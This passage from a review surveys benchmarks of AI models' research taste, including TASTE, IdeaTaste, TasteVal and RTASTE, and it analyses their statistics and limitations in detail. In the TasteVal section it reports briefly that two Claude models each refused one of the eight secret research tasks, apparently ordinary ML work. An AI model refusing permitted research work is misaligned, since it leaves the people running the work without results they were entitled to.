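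Models' proposals may also be too similar to one another. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that ideas from language models are less diverse than human papers and cluster around a few patterns. A laboratory running many copies of one model could therefore get a thousand similar proposals, which would leave even an excellent judge little to choose from.

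### What retrospective tests can miss

A model may remember how an idea turned out. Wen and colleagues took the most care to prevent this, using ideas that postdate the model's knowledge, restricting its searches to earlier papers, and adding the unpublished set. Jiang's Llama model has knowledge up to December 2023, six months into the period it is supposed to predict, but he mistakenly treats those six months as a safety margin. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so the overlap doesn't obviously explain the gap between them, but it could inflate both scores. The poor results in *TastyBench* are more striking because all three models came out after the papers had gathered their citations, so memory should have helped.

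Ye and colleagues checked whether models remembered awards by comparing their scores on awards from before and after the cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 47.2% on the older papers to 29.5% on the newer ones, as expected if it remembered some awards, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.5% to 28.7%. The two sets of papers may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't separate memory from judgement. A cleaner test would use experiments whose results have never appeared anywhere, as TasteVal does by asking models to predict the scores of its own experiments.

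Even with no leakage, published papers are a filtered sample. Most failed ideas never become papers, and the authors and usually some reviewers thought the published ones were worth the effort. In a laboratory, most proposals may fail, and researchers must first decide whether to run an experiment at all. *TastyBench* notes that its test cannot show whether a model recognises an idea that won't work. Only the 33 unpublished pairs in these studies come close to the laboratory's situation, and accuracy on them was 13 points lower than on the main test.

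Citation counts also depend on how fashionable the topic is, how famous the authors are and how much compute they had, and early counts understate work that the field is slow to appreciate. Tong and colleagues match papers by field and date, which removes some of this bias but not the effect of reputation. Ye and colleagues show the models each paper's authors, so recognising a well-known name could help. Citations don't closely track algorithmic efficiency either. A new benchmark can gather thousands of citations without making any model cheaper to train, while a company's most valuable training method may go uncited because the company keeps it secret. *TastyBench* argues that citation velocity favours practical improvements that other researchers can quickly reuse, but acknowledges that it is a flawed measure.

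Tong and colleagues offer a different defence, which is that a model trained only on citations also agrees with peer reviewers. On 611 pairs of conference submissions, the 30-billion-parameter version picked the one with the higher review score 87.7% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. Each pair matched a submission from the top tenth with one from the bottom tenth, so the test mainly shows that the model can tell very strong papers from very weak ones. Reviewers may also be influenced by the field's fashions. But many research decisions never have a clear outcome, and for those Anthropic uses agreement among experienced researchers as the standard.

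## Tests that compare models' choices with researchers' choices

Anthropic's *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures how often a model prefers the same AI safety research proposal as an experienced researcher. Results in AI safety are often hard to check. For example, whether a model is being deceptive depends on what it believes and intends, which researchers can't observe directly.

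### Turning researchers' opinions into an answer key

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, in which one or two people spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to a question that might have prompted it. One question was why defences against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail in use. The final set had 45 questions, some of which Baig and colleagues wrote themselves. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering kept three per question, or 135 in total. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality but reduced novelty.

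Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored these proposals from 1 (typical model output) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher). For each question, four of them first assessed the three proposals alone and recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partner, and revised their scores. The pairs did not talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

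Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of someone in the other pair 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was 59% for preferences held with strong confidence. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement on preferences held with strong confidence was then 68%. Only that last result was clearly above chance, and it comes from just 58 comparisons, so it is hard to say how much the discussion added.

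The transcripts give some idea of which disagreements discussion can resolve. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by main cause and attributed 23% to misreading or confusing text, 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. In one case, a researcher liked a simple first check of whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model. Her partner found the idea unoriginal, and they still ranked the proposals differently after talking it over.

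For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, if that researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion. The two proposals could answer different questions. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal that researcher preferred.

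Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. For each proposal, they used the score from a randomly chosen member of the other discussion pair, so the two scores they compared often came from different people. Using only researchers who had scored both proposals gives 83%, but this covers 50 of the 92 proposal pairs. The estimate also depends on which proposal pairs the ten-appearance limit removes, and random removals gave estimates between 70% and 82%.

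The answers mostly reflect the views of three researchers, who supplied 79 of the 92, including 38 from one of them. In 16 pairs of proposals, the scores from the other discussion pair mostly favoured the proposal that the benchmark counts as wrong.

### Why the models' scores on TASTE are hard to rank

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Claude Fable 5), with an average of 52%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A model that guessed every answer would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

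Guessing would also produce a spread of scores this wide. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would typically beat the worst by about 19 points, which is the gap between Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single guesser has about a 4% chance of scoring 60% or more, but the best of 19 would do so about half the time. These calculations treat the 92 pairs as independent, but some proposals appear in ten pairs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

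Small differences in the prompt can also change how the models rank. For the headline scores, each model predicted a particular researcher's preference. When the models gave their own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the strongest models on general tests of agents, yet both scored close to 50% on the headline measure. That could mean research judgement doesn't come automatically with other abilities, but 92 pairs are too few to tell.

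Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it rose by a similar amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% when it could see those questions. But on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, it scored only 31%, and most other models also did badly.

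A likely reason is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which they had been told to ignore. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models scored an average of 17 points higher on these 18 pairs. Fable 5 still scored only 47% on them, and its score on the other 74 pairs fell to 61%. The 69% is therefore the most favourable of several results from small groups of pairs.

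### Choosing a project's next direction

The proposals in TASTE are separate projects, but a researcher in the middle of a project has the narrower choice of what to do next given the results so far. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built 80 such choices from 19 machine-learning papers that appeared between December 2025 and February 2026. A model reads the project's goal, the hypotheses tested and the main results, then picks between two directions, one from the paper's own suggestions for future work and the other from a similar paper.

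Each of the eight models in the study saw every pair in both orders. They picked the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. In the remaining 12.5% to 28.7%, their choice changed with the order, so they had no stable preference to compare with the authors'.

Trehan and Chopra give 25% as the random baseline. As in Wen and colleagues' test, this is too low for models that usually give the same answer in both orders. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 80% of pairs, so its chance level is half of that, 40%, and its score of 45.0% is hardly better. Gemini 3 Pro was about as consistent and scored 67.5%, well above chance.

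Order mattered even more in an earlier version with three options. On 35 questions, Qwen3 Max picked the authors' direction 26% of the time when it was listed first and 69% of the time when it was listed last. In TASTE, too, models whose answers changed more with the order tended to score lower. A laboratory that uses a model to rank proposals would need to try several orders, or much of the ranking could reflect where each proposal appeared in the prompt.

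When one model consistently rejected the researchers' direction, others often did too. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the alternative in both orders. Changing the prompt left most of these choices unchanged. In one example, researchers who had developed a method for adapting language models wanted to build it into existing software for running them. GPT-5.2 Pro classed that as engineering and chose to test whether the method generalised. Either plan could be better, and Trehan and Chopra say that the researchers' choice is not objectively correct.

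Models could score well on this comparison without sharing the authors' judgment. Always picking the option closer in wording and subject to the rest of the paper would match the authors' direction in 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%, which is higher than any model scored. Ten people who tried 23 of the pairs chose the authors' direction in 61% of their answers. Each person saw the options in only one order, and most had a bachelor's degree and a few years' experience, so this result is weak evidence of how experts compare with the models.

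### Matching what a whole field publishes next

A model that disagrees with one group of authors may still agree with many of their colleagues, so *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compares models with entire research communities. The researchers collected papers published up to the end of 2025 in four fields: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents built on six language models searched these papers and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with papers published in the same fields between January and August 2026.

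The comparison covers the literature each document cites and the idea it proposes. To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and records which headings match. Rare matches, such as a shared research plan, count more than common ones.

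Researchers in the same field rarely duplicate each other's work, so the 2026 papers score only 11% to 14% on this weighted measure when compared with one another, depending on the field. Zhong and colleagues call this score the human level. On average, the models' proposals reached about 18% of the human level for ideas and about 26% of the corresponding level for citations.

These percentages partly reflect an unequal comparison. A researcher who published in August 2026 could respond to work from that spring, but the agents could search nothing later than 2025. Most experiments also compared only 300 proposals with between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, although writing as many proposals as there were papers closed little of the gap. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have seen some of the papers in training. If so, it did not help them much, since they matched fewer ideas than the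 two older models.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the problems a field works on but have trouble turning them into the approaches the field chooses. For example, one 2026 paper deals with models made of many specialised parts, called experts, that a computer has to keep loading into memory. In that paper, researchers retrained the component that selects the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One language model's proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts to load in advance. Another proposal from the same language model matched the paper's approach.

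The detailed figures only partly support this conclusion. In machine-learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an assigned topic matched the problems of 1.8% of the 2026 papers, compared with 28.3% when the papers were matched against each other. The figures for approaches were 0.1% and 4.0%. The model did worse on approaches, but it also missed nearly all the problems. Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level in every category, so it was not especially weak on approaches.

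### Whether disagreement is error or insight

All these tests have a ceiling because they measure how closely a model's choices match those of current researchers. Suppose that two researchers are equally accurate, make independent mistakes, and agree on 77% of pairs of proposals. Each would then pick the better proposal about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would therefore score only 87% against either researcher, less than the 100% scored by a model that copied all of that researcher's choices, including the mistakes. Under the same assumptions, a model that scores 60% picks the better proposal 64% of the time.

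However, the mistakes may not be independent. Researchers who read the same papers and trained in the same programmes could agree 77% of the time because they follow the same fashions. A model could also raise its score by learning individual researchers' habits. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier scores, the models often relied on simple rules about which techniques a particular person liked.

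The models and the researchers also seem to value different things. Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare the proposals in each pair for importance, tractability and novelty. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' answers were only weakly correlated with those ratings (0.07 to 0.23) and more closely followed the models' ratings of novelty. The models may misjudge importance, or the few researchers who supplied most of the answers may give novelty too much weight, but the benchmark counts every disagreement as the model's error.

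A model that reliably matched experienced researchers' taste but did not exceed it would still be useful, because it could screen thousands of proposals that no person has time to read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's employees, working with capable models, have far more ideas than it can pursue. However, agreement scores could not show whether a model's taste was better than the researchers'.

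IdeaTaste directly tests whether unusual proposals are worse. Eleven reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. Half of the documents in each group shared an idea with a document in the other group, and the other half did not. Each document received two reviews, and the table gives average scores out of 100.

| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
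|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that match a proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals that match a paper | 39.2 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| Papers that match no proposal | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals that match no paper | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that proposals outside the human record are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers expected these proposals to succeed less often than the matching proposals, by about 8 points. But the overall ratings differed by only about 1 point, which is very small for 48 documents in each group.

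The reviewers' opinions are also open to doubt. They identified the AI proposals as AI-written in 86% of reviews, so some may have marked them down for that reason. They also belong to the same research culture as the people who wrote the papers. Nobody tested whether the proposals worked, which matters because the researchers Wen and colleagues tested were close to chance at predicting which of two ideas would do better.

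The ratings of individual models are stronger evidence against using agreement as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the papers' average of 49.5. Reviewers rated its proposals above the papers for soundness and contribution, but well below them for expected success. These ratings are rough because each model had only 16 proposals, but the gap between the two models is large. Llama 4 Scout may have matched more ideas because vague proposals are easier to match.

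The typical proposal that no researcher would have made is therefore probably a little worse than one that a researcher did make, but a few exceptions could matter a great deal. One of Forethought's interviewees believed that a small number of experiments account for most progress. If so, the average quality of unusual ideas matters less than whether a laboratory can recognise the best ones.

### Judging the next step with hindsight

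A test can let a model outscore people by judging both with knowledge of what happened later. Anthropic did this with records of its researchers using Claude Code, its coding agent, between January and March 2026. The sessions were open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a point where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models were given the session up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

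Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion (November 2025) 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's (April 2026) 64% of the time. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement, because it chose moments when the researcher could have done better. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

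The two sets together give a rough idea of how a model would do across a whole session. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time when the researcher was going wrong and 20% of the time otherwise, it would have the better suggestion in most cases only if the researcher was going wrong at more than two-thirds of moments. Anthropic doesn't report how common such moments are. A model could still help without being better on average, for example by proposing an alternative whenever a researcher seems stuck, as long as the researcher can tell which suggestions to ignore.

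The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the models faced the same situations. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge may also be biased towards the way Claude models reason, although the 20% result shows that it doesn't always rate their choices higher.

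Hindsight also biases the comparison. The judge knows that the researcher's step led to a detour, but nobody followed the model's suggestion, so any problems it would have caused are unknown. To find out whether the suggestion was better, somebody would have to let the model choose and then run the experiment.

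## Experiments in which models choose what to run

In TasteVal, a benchmark Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, the model chooses the experiments and a separate agent, the Coder, carries them out. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the final result with what human experts achieved under the same rules.

### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn call the model under test the Researcher. It can read the task, search the web, keep notes and describe experiments, but it cannot run experiment code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so programming skill should not affect the comparison. The Coder is not told whether a person or a model designed the experiment.

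Most experiments produce a submission, such as a trained model. The Researcher sees its score on a validation set, but the final score comes from a separate test set that only the Coder can read. If the Researcher keeps whichever submission had the best validation score, the final score may be lower than expected, because the validation score was partly due to luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn use eight tasks, which they keep secret so that no model can train on them. The tasks include choosing pretraining data, training language models, fine-tuning existing models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Some use images. Every task has a continuous score with room for results far better than an expert's. An expert can make good progress on each task with a single chip.

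Each attempt gets 40 hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used in AI, and must finish within 120 hours overall. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so a model can think and write at any length between experiments within the 120-hour limit.

For the human comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. All had research experience related to their task and were paid to do 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

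This baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert. A multiplier of 1 means that a model's typical attempt matches the best expert on a task, out of an average of three. Top researchers at a leading company might do better, so the baseline doesn't show how models compare with them.

### Turning scores into compute multipliers

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the compute that each needed to reach the lower final score. If an expert finishes at 1 after 40 hours and a model passes 1 after 20 hours on its way to 1.5, the model's compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model finishes with the lower score, the multiplier is the expert's time to reach that score divided by the model's. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts needed about 7% of the budget, or a little under three hours, to match what o1 achieved in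 40.

Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, first across a model's six attempts at a task and then across tasks. Multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another therefore average to 1.

Comparing a model directly with the experts works badly when their abilities are far apart. If two weak models both finish below the score of the expert's first submission, they get the same multiplier even if one is much better. For a model that beats the expert, the multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached the expert's final score, so any later improvement doesn't change it.

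To get around this, Jaffe and Sherburn use GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5 as reference points. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, giving the experts the same date as Opus 4.8. They then convert the result into a multiplier relative to the experts, using models that can be compared with both the experts and the other reference. Suppose one such model needs the same compute as the experts to reach a given score, but twice as much as Opus 5. Opus 5 must then be twice as efficient as the experts, so a newer model that is 1.2 times as efficient as Opus 5 would get a multiplier of 2.4.

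This conversion assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. The ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each one. The multipliers of the newest models are therefore partly guesswork, but the recent trend barely depends on the conversion. When they compared every model directly with the experts instead, the typical estimate of the doubling time was still between 2.5 and 3 months.

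### Faster progress on one measure but not the other

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table gives results for nine of them. The last column shows final scores, regardless of how quickly the model reached them, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak submission and 1 is the experts' result.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Final score relative to experts |
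|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30, and is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, as did Fable 5.1, but scoring every model on the other seven lowers its multiplier only slightly, to 2.25. OpenAI has since released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, but neither was tested.

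The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. However, an unusually easy or hard task tends to shift all the models' multipliers in the same direction, so Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's multiplier.

Until GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54). Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0). The faster rate is consistent with the table, where the multiplier rises from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5, about three doublings in a little over nine months.

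The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the date from the data, then repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the results. The break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of them and at a nearby release in most of the others. Without the two newest models, 82% of the resampled versions still showed a break. The multiplier also began to rise faster relative to general capability, doubling every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of every 15.7.

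Final scores tell a different story. They have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant break.

Both trends can be right, because scores usually rise quickly at the start of an attempt and slowly towards the end, so the same improvement is worth more compute when it comes closer to the expert's final score. Suppose an expert scores 0.4 after 2 hours, 0.8 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that finishes at 0.4 has a compute multiplier of 2 ÷ 40, or 0.05. If the next model finishes at 0.8, its score is twice as high and its multiplier is five times as high, at 0.25. If the one after that finishes at 1.0, its score is only a quarter higher, but its multiplier is four times as high, at 1.

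The real results follow this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose roughly tenfold and the final score about threefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose eightfold, but the final score rose only 1.6-fold. Shortening the budget for every attempt leaves out the flattest part of the curves and also brings the two trends closer together. The recent doubling time of the compute multiplier gets longer, while that of the final score falls to 10.5 months with a 5-hour budget.

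The compute multiplier is more useful than the final score to a laboratory that wants to know how many chips a model's judgement can save. But the multiplier's recent acceleration depends partly on how flat the experts' curves are after many hours. If an expert runs out of ideas at hour 20, a model that does slightly better can appear to save a lot of compute. The final scores are also too noisy to rule out an acceleration. The most likely date for a break in their trend was again the release of GPT-5.2, and a break that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

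Recent models do better than older ones partly because they keep making progress for longer. After hour 30, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved on their selected submission, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often did little more than adjust the settings of their first valid submission.

The experts still worked differently from the best models. They proposed an average of 49 experiments per attempt, usually with one change in each, and cancelled about five. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24, often with several training runs in each, and usually cancelled one only because of a bug. Despite its multiplier of 1.72, it was worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise, because it rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

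### What the improvement consists of

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 submissions from 18 models by how new their ideas were. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "Composed" ones combine published methods in a new way, "Modified" ones change the structure of at least one method, and "Invented" ones contain a structural component not found in the literature. None of the 540 submissions counted as Invented, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts.

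The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Most model submissions with a multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, and most of those above it were Composed. The lack of inventions may only show that 40 hours on one chip is too little for a new method to improve results. Still, TasteVal provides no evidence that models can produce the new ideas that might be needed once the known methods have been combined.

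More thinking appears to help. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. In another version, Opus 5 could not sit idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and reasons for stopping an experiment early, and searched more of the literature. On six tasks, this version was 1.38 times as efficient with compute as ordinary Opus 5 at maximum effort and cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement, so the added benefit is uncertain.

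A laboratory that is short of chips for experiments could get more than twice as much from the same experiments by having the model think longer, if the gain from low to maximum effort carried over to its own work. The thinking also needs chips, but a large laboratory's experiments may use far more compute than the model that plans them.

Dividing the work between two agents could put models at a disadvantage, because the Researcher never sees the code. Some of the researchers Owen interviewed thought people need to know implementation details to understand results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The single agent carried out about three times as many training runs as the pair but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to respond to noise in the validation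 score. It cost $101 per attempt instead of $190. The results show no sign that seeing the code helped, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Most research problems have no ready-made score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation set, and told the Researcher only that somebody would score the final result. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but both are large. The comparison is unfair to the models because the experts kept their validation scores. Without those scores, the experts might also have lost half their efficiency.

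Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often used public datasets similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part were often a poor predictor of the real score. Deciding how to measure success is part of research taste, but the standard version of TasteVal tests little of this skill.

In the last side experiment, models predicted the validation scores of 1,173 experiments, given the task and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn measured each error as a multiple of the typical change from one score to the next in that attempt. Always predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of noise in training and scoring.

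Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and their average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This improvement is much slower than the recent growth in the compute multiplier, which suggests that the multiplier is not growing mainly because models predict scores more accurately. A researcher can also choose well without knowing exact scores, as long as they can tell which experiment is more promising.

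### Reasons to adjust the result up or down

The tasks are easier than research at a leading company in ways that probably favour models. Each needs only one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. The Researcher doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point "messiness" scale, compared with about 3.7 for an early set of METR's tasks. But these are their own ratings, and they acknowledge that the kinds of messiness their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

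The experts also had more trouble with the rules. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with about 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejections became much less common as the experts gained experience. Jaffe and Sherburn do not see the rejections as clear evidence that the experts underperformed, because rejections used no chip time and no expert ran out of the 120 hours. Still, learning how to write for the Coder took effort that the experts could have put into the problem. The Coder may also follow descriptions from other Claude models more easily than descriptions from people.

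Other biases put the models at a disadvantage instead. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the best prompts and software for the models, and they kept Opus 4.8 as the Coder even though newer models exist. The models also spent far less than the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and all the agents, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123.

Most of the expert's cost is salary, at $119 an hour. The chip costs $2.50 an hour, or $100 for the full 40 hours. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the result with the best validation score, but this would take 32 times as much experiment compute. A company with money but no spare chips would do better to spend the savings on more thinking within each attempt, assuming the model can still make use of it.

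Jaffe and Sherburn think that a multiplier for laboratories that run many experiments at once is probably growing faster than the one they measure, but they have no data on it. It could also be smaller than theirs, because a team that can run 50 experiments at once doesn't need to know which one will work, as long as a good one is among them. Better judgement would then save less in each round, although the team would still need it to interpret the results and plan the next round.

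The rate of improvement may not last either. So far, models have improved by getting better at tuning and combining known methods. Progress could slow if further gains require new ideas, or speed up if companies start training models specifically to design experiments. Forecasters who include the recent trend in their forecasts get earlier dates for advanced AI, but they assume that skills TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly.

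### Letting models choose the question

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) gave models more freedom to choose what to study. Six models read seven papers on language processing, along with their code. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments that might show whether a new direction deserved a larger study. The papers had come out in August or September 2026, so there was little follow-up work to copy.

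Before the experiments ran, the model named a quantity that each one would measure and a threshold for success, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points. It then gave the probability of passing each threshold and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol built and ran each experiment, with at most 45 minutes on one chip. They attempted all 415 proposals, including those ranked last, and completed 412. Attempting every proposal avoids a weakness of tests based on published papers, which mostly leave out ideas that failed.

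Three language models judged the completed experiments. An experiment was "sound" if it followed the plan and gave valid evidence, and "valuable" if its research value was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Two more judges searched the literature, and an experiment was "new" if neither found close earlier work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 met all three conditions. About three in five experiments from the four larger models did so, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3.

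Many of these experiments were new only because the papers were so recent. Kanke also asked the six models to list ten follow-up experiments after reading each paper, without searching the literature, and 44% of the proposals matched something on these lists. Language-model reviewers judged that only 5% of the completed experiments opened a new direction. They judged that 73 of the 194 good experiments both went beyond the original paper and were hard to think of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about two-thirds of all the experiments rated this way.

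The models also tended to have the same ideas, so using several different models does not guarantee variety. For a paper on generating text faster, the four larger models made eight sets of proposals, and all eight began with the same check of an argument in the paper's appendix.

Language models gave all these ratings, so the totals are only approximate. The two judges of novelty often disagreed, as did the three auditors who assessed whether each experiment had followed its plan. Two of the auditors were also among the models being tested. The auditors did better in a small check, where they caught deliberate errors in eight of ten experiments and flagged none of the ten originals. No human researchers took part, so the results can't show whether people would have proposed better experiments.

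#### Forecasts and rankings

An experiment that misses its threshold can still be useful. Four sets of proposals for one paper tested whether a model's own errors harm its output more than random errors do, and the reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Three set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests, which required a confidence interval to clear the threshold, and passed in only 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A model's pass rate therefore depends more on how it sets thresholds than on how good its ideas are.

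The forecasts are a fairer test, because a model that sets a strict threshold can also give a low probability of passing it. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for forecasts that used the average pass rate from the other papers, so the models had some ability to predict their results.

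However, designing the experiments gave the models no measurable advantage in forecasting. Kanke gave the paper and the five plans to a fresh copy of the same model, which had not read the code or searched the literature. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the designer's. The difference was 0.006 in the designer's favour, with an interval that included zero. One reason may be that each plan had to be detailed enough for another model to carry out, so it contained most of what the designer knew.

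The rankings were less impressive. A model's top choice was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the top choice was only 3 percentage points better than the experiment the model wrote down first, with an interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better. The two were the same experiment in 47% of cases.

Models tended to write the most obvious experiments first, then rank them highest. Their top choices were also more likely to pass the threshold, so they may have favoured safe experiments. But the top choice from each set was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. The models knew, however, that all five experiments would run whatever the ranking, and they might have ranked more carefully if only some could go ahead.

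#### One agent or a team

Each model also worked as a team of four copies. Two drafted experiments independently, a third criticised the drafts, and a fourth chose and revised the final five. Of those five, a team averaged 0.71 more sound, valuable and new experiments than a single agent did. The 95% interval runs from 0.10 fewer to 1.52 more, so Kanke could not show that teams were better.

The study covered only seven papers, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from working in teams. The two smaller models gained the most, with about one extra good experiment in every set of five. Opus 5.5 did as well alone as in a team. Teams cost $23.93 for each set of five experiments, compared with $15.31 for a model working alone, and produced slightly fewer good experiments per dollar.

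The result applies to only one way of organising a team. The copy that made the final decision could not search the literature or read the code, and the copies had only one round of criticism. They were also all copies of the same model, which may explain why the team mostly changed the design of the experiments, for example by adding stricter thresholds, and had little effect on the choice of research questions.

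## Research projects carried out by AI agents

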